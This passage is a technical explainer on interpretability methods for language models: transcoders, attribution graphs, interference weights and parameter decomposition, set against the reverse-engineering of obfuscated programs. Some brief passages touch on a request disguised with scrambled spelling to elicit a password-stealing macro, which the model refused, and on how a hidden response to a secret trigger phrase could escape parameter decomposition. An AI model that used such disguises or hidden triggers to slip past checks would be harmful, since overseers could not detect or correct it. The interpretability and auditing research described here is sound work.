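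The scores can also be wrong. Chanin tested several common measures of autoencoder quality on data with known features, using a dictionary that contained only true feature directions and returned their exact values. On one measure, this dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

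## What does tracing a single input reveal in a network?

A sparse autoencoder lists features that seem to be active at one layer, but it doesn't show how the network uses them to predict the next word. An analyst of a virtualized program has a similar problem, and one solution is to record a single run and use slicing to keep only the instructions that contributed to the result. An attribution graph similarly shows how features influenced each other and the output on a single prompt.

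### Replacing neurons with transcoders

A language model's attention layers move information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use neurons to process each token separately. Many of these neurons are polysemantic, so tracing a result back through them would give a list of neurons with no clear meaning. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the MLP layers with transcoders before tracing.

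A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it receives. A transcoder receives a layer's input *x* and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer's computation:

*a* = JumpReLU(*Ex*)

*ŷ* = *Da*

The list *a* holds the feature activations, and *ŷ* is the predicted output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts *E*, *D* and the thresholds to make the prediction accurate while keeping few features active.

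Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers, which shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and if the model really does this, the shorter graph omits it.

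The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When the researchers replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with transcoders at once, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easier text would probably give a higher figure.

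### Building a graph for one prompt

To make the substitute match the original model on a chosen prompt, the researchers run the original on that prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the divisors its normalization steps use to rescale activations. They hold both fixed in the substitute and add an error term wherever a transcoder's prediction differs from the real layer's output. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

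With the attention patterns and divisors fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a constant weight. The weight adds up all the direct routes between the two features, including those through attention layers. Invented numbers show how a "say Austin" feature might receive its input:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
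| "Texas" | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 60% |
| "say a capital" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| "pottery" | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.3 | 15% |

The effects add up to 2, so the feature's activation is 2 if its threshold is lower. Each effect becomes an arrow in the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. To measure a node's influence, they multiply the shares along each path from it to the output, then add up the results. If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin" and gets 80% of its own input from "Dallas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" accounts for 48% of the input to "say Austin". They use absolute values, so a feature that suppresses an answer also counts as influential. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which typically leaves one node in ten and one arrow in 500.

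Nearly every active feature in a network contributes a little to the output, so tracing an input requires a cutoff for which contributions to keep. Slicing a program does not, because an instruction either contributed to the result or did not. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known example comes from the companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

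The researchers read texts that activated each feature and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, the "Dallas" group activates "Texas", and the word "capital" activates "say a capital". Both paths lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and the direct one.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

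The Sacramento test gives the strongest evidence because the researchers used their explanation to produce a specific new answer. The changes in the features are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a direct arrow is almost certain to pass such a test, because the researchers keep the attention patterns fixed and measure the same linear effect that defines the arrow. Only effects that travel further along really test the graph. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values, rather than just switch them off, to change the model's answer.

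Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Errors that build up

The 30-million-feature transcoder used for the Dallas prompt has an average normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, but the share of error in a particular graph can be quite different. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the answer goes back to words in the prompt. The other 39% starts at error terms, which have no incoming arrows and no interpretation.

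Error terms also hide a problem that appears only when researchers change something. Suppose two layers in a row each multiply their input by 3, but their transcoders multiply by 2.5. For an input of 2, the correct values are 6 and 18. Error terms of 1 and 3 make the substitute match exactly. If a researcher raises the input to 4, the error terms stay the same:

| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
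|---|---|---|
| Original, input 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Substitute, input 4 | 2.5 × 4 + 1 = 11 | 2.5 × 11 + 3 = 30.5 |
| Change from input 2, original | 6 | 18 |
| Change from input 2, substitute | 5 | 12.5 |

The substitute reproduces 83% of the change after one layer but only 69% after two.

Ameisen and colleagues found this kind of accumulation in the 18-layer model. One layer after a change, the effects in the substitute and the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement became much worse over later layers, especially in the size of the effects, and larger transcoders did not fix this. The graphs did better in another test on 20 prompts, where the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments,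 but long chains of features need separate testing.

Error terms dominate some graphs. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a password-stealing macro, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

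### Why a single input reduces interference

In the invented example, "pottery" has the largest weight to "say Austin", but it has no effect because it isn't active. Weights like this are common under superposition, because overlapping directions can give two features a strong connection even if no text activates both.

Ameisen and colleagues looked at these weights directly and found that many of the strongest connections for a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games. In a broader sample, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

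A graph for one prompt leaves out all connections from inactive features. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, an average of 235 features are active per token, or about one in 128,000. The graph therefore excludes much of the possible interference, and a researcher doesn't have to decide which of the unused weights are accidental. Interference among the active features remains. The small number of active features is partly a product of the method, since training penalises transcoders for using many at once.

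### What one prompt leaves out

A recording of `f(12, 3)` contains no subtraction, and an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt likewise shows nothing that the model does only on other prompts. The graph can also omit causes of the answer it is meant to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because of this suppression, but a graph of active features doesn't show it. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", much as an analyst would record `f` on a second input.

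Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap in the graph. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because attention finds the earlier word that followed "Aunt". The graph shows information arriving from "Sally" but not why attention selected that word. Coogan and colleagues' slices of virtualized programs had a similar gap, which they could fill with a separate search for tests. Ameisen and colleagues had no comparable automatic method for attention, and they report that this made the graph essentially useless for many prompts.

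Two recordings, one for each branch, cover all of `f`. A researcher could treat every ReLU in a network as a branch, but even a layer with 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, about a million billion. Most differences between these combinations probably don't matter for understanding the model. Attention patterns vary continuously, so they don't divide into a list of cases.

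Researchers therefore have no agreed way to tell whether two prompts follow the same path, or whether they have covered every path. Learned features don't solve this problem, because they can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The model might still use one mechanism for all of them, with its parts divided among different features. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generalization they find by matching features across prompts as a lower bound.

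### Combining graphs from many prompts

Addition is easier to study because researchers can list every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. Some features identify the numbers being added. Others respond to combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and activate features for the last digit of the answer. A parallel path estimates the answer's size.

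When researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in 36 + 59, the network's answer changed from 95 to 98, so only the last digit changed. Checking features against a complete list of sums also revealed mistakes in the researchers' labels. After reading ordinary texts, they had labelled one feature as "the answer ends in 5", which would include 7 + 8, but the feature was specific to "6 plus 9". Nobody can list every harmful request, so the label of a feature about harmful requests can't be checked this way.

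Ameisen and colleagues weighted each connection by how often and how strongly its two features were active together in ordinary text. This removed many puzzling connections from the game-name feature. But the result depends heavily on those statistics, and the method can miss a feature that keeps another one inactive, since the two are rarely active together.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights. Other researchers have tried to automate the comparison of prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a system that starts with one graph from Gemma-2-2B and has a language model write four or five related prompts with the same sentence structure but different names. If a feature responds to both Dallas and Oakland, for instance, it can't be specific to Texas.

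*ADAG* (2026) traces each prompt in a set of questions about state capitals. Its system records which inputs each neuron draws on and which outputs it affects, then sorts the neurons into 64 groups with similar records. A language model describes each group, and one group corresponds to Dallas and Texas. The paper also cites work by Arora and colleagues, who found a very similar two-step route in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This makes it less likely that the route is specific to Claude, but all these prompts ask for the same kind of fact.

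### Testing an explanation over a range of inputs

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to test an explanation that is meant to hold for many inputs. It adapts abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that replaces exact values with simpler descriptions. For example, an analyst who keeps only the sign of each number can still conclude that the product of two negative numbers is positive.

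In their version, the explanation is a readable program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates them back. The explanation has to pass four tests:

| What the test compares | One step, starting from the network's own values | All steps so far, starting from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values | The step gives the same symbols as the network | The steps together give the same symbols as the network |
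| Final output | Replacing that part of the network leaves the output unchanged | Replacing all parts up to that point leaves the output unchanged |

The last column is necessary because small errors can accumulate, as they do in transcoders. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on half of them. With twenty steps, it could be wrong on all of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that an influential earlier study of a network for modular addition tested the steps separately but not together.

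The researchers applied the tests to that network and to a small transformer they had trained on a logic problem. The transformer receives a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" and has to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies it. Each formula has ten clauses and at most five variables, so there are at most 32 choices. The researchers concluded that the first half of the transformer reads the clauses and the second half tries different choices. They report evidence that their explanations of both networks satisfy the four conditions.

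Unlike an attribution graph, such an explanation includes claims about inputs nobody has traced. But both networks are tiny, and the researchers had to find the explanations before they could test them. The method also requires the explanation to use discrete values, which suits logical formulas better than shades of meaning in text.

Abstract interpretation of ordinary programs can prove a property for every input. Palumbo and colleagues require agreement only with high probability on a chosen range of inputs, and estimate that probability from random samples. If 1,000 samples show no disagreement, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

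## Can the weights be separated into simpler mechanisms?

A network's weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them could cover inputs that nobody has traced. Similarly, a disassembler shows both branches of a function even if an analyst has recorded only one run of it. Analysts reading an obfuscated program this way delete the instructions that don't affect the program's result and study the rest. The closest counterpart to those instructions in a network is a connection between two features that exists only because their directions overlap.

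### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these unwanted connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

To describe a network in terms of features, researchers multiply the matrices between one set of features and another, which gives a "virtual weight" for every pair. In the pentagon example, two neurons store five features, and the network reads them back along the same directions. The network's ten weights, two for each feature, produce 25 virtual weights, one from each feature to each output. The virtual weight is 1 from a feature to its own output, 0.309 to each neighbour's output and −0.809 to each of the other two. If the network's task is to reproduce the features, only the five virtual weights of 1 are wanted, and the other 20 are interference from the overlapping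 directions.

Suppose someone could delete the connection of −0.809 from feature 3 to output 1. With the same bias and ReLU as before, output 1 would change as follows:

| Active features | Correct value of output 1 | With the connection | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.691 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |

The deletion reduces the error in the third row and increases it in the fourth. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the third case is 19 times as common as the fourth, so the network's average error falls.

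Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the actual virtual weights and the ideal ones the network could have if training were able to set each virtual weight separately. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if deleting it alone noticeably raises the average error on the data, and otherwise it is interference.

In one toy experiment, the researchers trained two networks to reproduce 100 features through 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other. A harder task required the network to represent 128 features in 16 dimensions and combine them. In this task, real connections and interference overlapped in size, so an analyst couldn't separate them by discarding the small weights. The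 researchers had seen the same overlap in an earlier language model.

Both definitions take too much computation for large models because they require work on every pair of features, and ten million features form 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore tried four measures that need less computation: a weight's size, its average effect, its average effect with important targets counted more heavily, and how often it has any effect. These measures looked more promising when the researchers judged them by how much useful effect they preserved rather than by how many real weights they found.

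### Why interference is not junk code

Interference can affect the output, as the table shows, so filtering it out, unlike eliminating dead code, changes what the network computes. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. An analyst who ignored interference might understand what the network had learned to do and still miss a way to break it.

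The researchers think interference quite likely matters less for alignment, which is whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. But they are not fully convinced, and they write that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny".

An analyst can delete a junk instruction from a program's file, but can't remove only the connection from feature 3 to output 1 by changing the pentagon's ten weights, because the same ten numbers produce all 25 connections. The filtered version therefore has to be a separate, larger network.

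*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The rewritten model has 331 million virtual weights.

The largest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model still continues "IN" with the correct "E" because its other parts outweigh this connection. Other large weights are useful, such as the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text, which promote pieces of Chinese characters.

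Turner, Wu and Batson then removed the virtual weights that had the least effect on the model's predictions. Removing 70% of them lowered the probability of the correct next token by a geometric average of about 1%, and removing 85% lowered it by about 7%. But the remaining 30% is still almost 100 million connections, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, about 48% were helpful on average, so a better filter would probably not shorten the description much. The researchers think describing the model in different units is more promising.

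### Reading a formula from the weights

In some very small networks, the weights are enough to recover the whole computation. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look mainly at whether each weight is positive, negative or close to zero. They propose that a network combines several inputs by connecting them to the same group of neurons, which they call a feature channel. The neurons in the group make up the feature's code. Different features can use overlapping groups, so a neuron can be polysemantic.

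One experiment used a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output, which has 288 weights and biases. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, including 3 and 11, 5 and 12, and 9 and 13. The network was trained to compute whether both inputs in any pair were true.

The raw table of weights showed no clear pattern. The researchers then put the columns for paired inputs next to each other and kept only the neurons that raised the output. In every remaining row, the two columns of a pair were nearly identical. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these neurons computes roughly

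ReLU(*x*₃ + *x*₁₁ − *b*)

where *b* is large enough that one true input has little effect. This is an approximate AND, as in the constructions for computing in superposition.

Neuron 4 responds to four different pairs, so it can't identify any of them alone. The network can tell a real pair from a false one because a real pair activates more neurons:

| True inputs | A pair in the formula? | Neurons that both inputs activate |
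|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | Yes | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 5 and 12 | Yes | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | Yes | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 3 and 5 | No | 6, 10, 15 |
| 3 and 4 | No | 0, 4 |

Other neurons lower the output in response to evidence against a pair. Neuron 3 has positive weights from inputs 3 and 4, so it becomes active when both are true and counteracts neurons 0 and 4. Its weights from inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs and largely cancel, so it hardly interferes with that real pair.

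This pattern also makes it possible to recover the formula from the first layer's weights alone, without running the network. Paired inputs have similar weights to some neurons and opposite weights to others, so Adler and colleagues ignored the signs and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar in size. They tested this on networks with various numbers of neurons, training ten on different random formulas at each setting. When a network had enough training data to learn its formula well, the procedure almost always recovered every pair.

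The procedure works because the researchers already knew that the formula consisted of pairs. It would pair up the inputs even if the network computed something else. The four-row method for scrambled arithmetic has the same weakness, since it can return a wrong answer if the expression isn't linear. With 16 inputs, however, an analyst can test a recovered formula on all 65,536 input combinations.

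The example doesn't test whether the method works with more features than neurons, because the network had twice as many neurons as pairs. It could have used one neuron for each pair, but training produced overlapping groups of neurons. Harder tests used groups of four inputs instead of pairs. Networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons began to make errors during training when the number of input groups reached the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks ran out of room for their codes.

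The complete explanations cover networks with one hidden layer that compute logical formulas or perform a simple one-dimensional vision task. For deeper networks, the researchers propose splitting each weight matrix into two, one that decodes the previous layer's features and one that encodes them for the next layer. They have made only preliminary attempts at this.

In larger models, researchers can combine the weights with features found by a sparse autoencoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) examines how such features connect to other parts of Gemma-2-9B, including which words they promote. This step doesn't require running text through the model, but the autoencoder learned its features from recorded activations. Strong connections can also be interference, so the paper checks its interpretations by removing features and observing the effect.

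### Splitting a matrix into components

Single weights are poor candidates for the parts of an ordinary network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that in Pythia-70M, barely half of the variation in how interpretable weights seemed came from the weights themselves, and the rest depended on which text the researchers used. Parameter decomposition instead looks for patterns across many weights.

The pentagon's ten weights form a small matrix:

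| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |

The weight matrix can be divided by row into two components, one for each neuron, but every feature except the first then needs both. Dividing it by column gives five components, each with one column filled in and zeros elsewhere. These also add up to the original matrix, and an input with only feature 2 needs only the second component.

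Parameter decomposition searches for a division like the second one without knowing the features in advance. The components must add up to the original weights, and each input should require as few of them as possible. Each component must also be simple; otherwise, the whole network would qualify as a single component.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains how it works. On each input, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, then runs the network again with only the most important ones. Training adjusts the components so that this second run gives the same output as the original network, while a penalty keeps them simple. The method needs a lot of memory because each component is as large as the whole network.

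Their stochastic version divides each weight matrix into much smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction to the output, as the pentagon's columns do. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance on a given input, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1. This leaves a subcomponent with importance 1 unchanged, but can shrink one with importance 0 by any amount or remove it. Training requires the output to stay almost the same whatever the random numbers are.

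Testing different combinations matters because two subcomponents can cancel. Suppose one adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as important. Someone simplifying an obfuscated program would delete such a pair, but parameter decomposition keeps it because the aim is to describe what the network does, even where a shorter calculation would give the same result.

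These methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including some that work on features in superposition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic version to transformers. The extended method recovered the expected two-step mechanism in a toy network that continues repeated sequences, and it found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small.

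### Reaching complete language models

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. Their version of the method tries random reductions and also searches for the ones that do the most damage. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, and the method used about 10,000. An average of 205 were important for each token.

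They compared several versions of the decomposed model with the original. The last column shows how far through its own training the original model was when it performed equally well:

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
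| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model well, but keeping only those the method marks as important loses a significant part of the model's ability. Reducing the others in deliberately chosen combinations does more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far these reductions moved the model's predictions from the original ones, with 0 meaning no difference. A 20-step search found a combination with a difference of 0.83, while a 160-step search found one with a difference of 25. The subcomponents marked as unimportant therefore can't be removed in every combination without changing the predictions, although the researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

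Many subcomponents were still interpretable. One pair, spread over several attention heads, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also used their understanding of the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. Their method gave more accurate predictions than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both for the same objective.

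*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) applies a related method to larger models. The method learns features from the activations and uses each one to switch a weight component on or off. It trains the components of each matrix to reproduce that matrix's output, which is a more direct training signal than the whole model's output.

They decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. These contain about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the original matrices. In Gemma-2-2B and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, they decomposed only one matrix per model.

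To test whether the components were interpretable, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one text that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Method of Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |

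The last row comes from a competing team's tests on single matrices, not from decompositions of whole models. On Qwen-3-8B, the transcoder did about as well as the new method, so training on the matrix's output may explain much of the improvement.

Cao and colleagues also dropped the training objectives that made the components add up to the original weights and remain removable in different combinations. These objectives had mixed or negative effects on their scores. The resulting components can be useful for interpreting and editing a model, but they aren't guaranteed to contain everything in its weights. The 67-million-parameter model is the largest complete example among these studies by the stricter requirements.

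### What a sum of components can miss

The requirement that components add up to the original weights may be wrong for some networks. Olah and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension, where positive values represent feature 1 and negative values represent feature 2. If the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough. But two separate mechanisms would each need a weight of 2, which would add up to 4. An analyst can treat the shared weight as one component that doubles either feature, but this is less natural when features share only some of their weights or need slightly different values for them.

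Parameter decomposition also depends on data. Although it describes fixed weights, it learns which ones belong together by running the network on text. If the network responds in a special way to a secret phrase that never appears in that text, the method could rate the weights behind this response as unimportant on every training input, and nothing in its training would correct the mistake.

Unlike a recording of a single run, a decomposition whose components and any remainder add up to the original weights must contain the secret response. But it might scatter the weights behind that response across unrelated components or leave them in the remainder.
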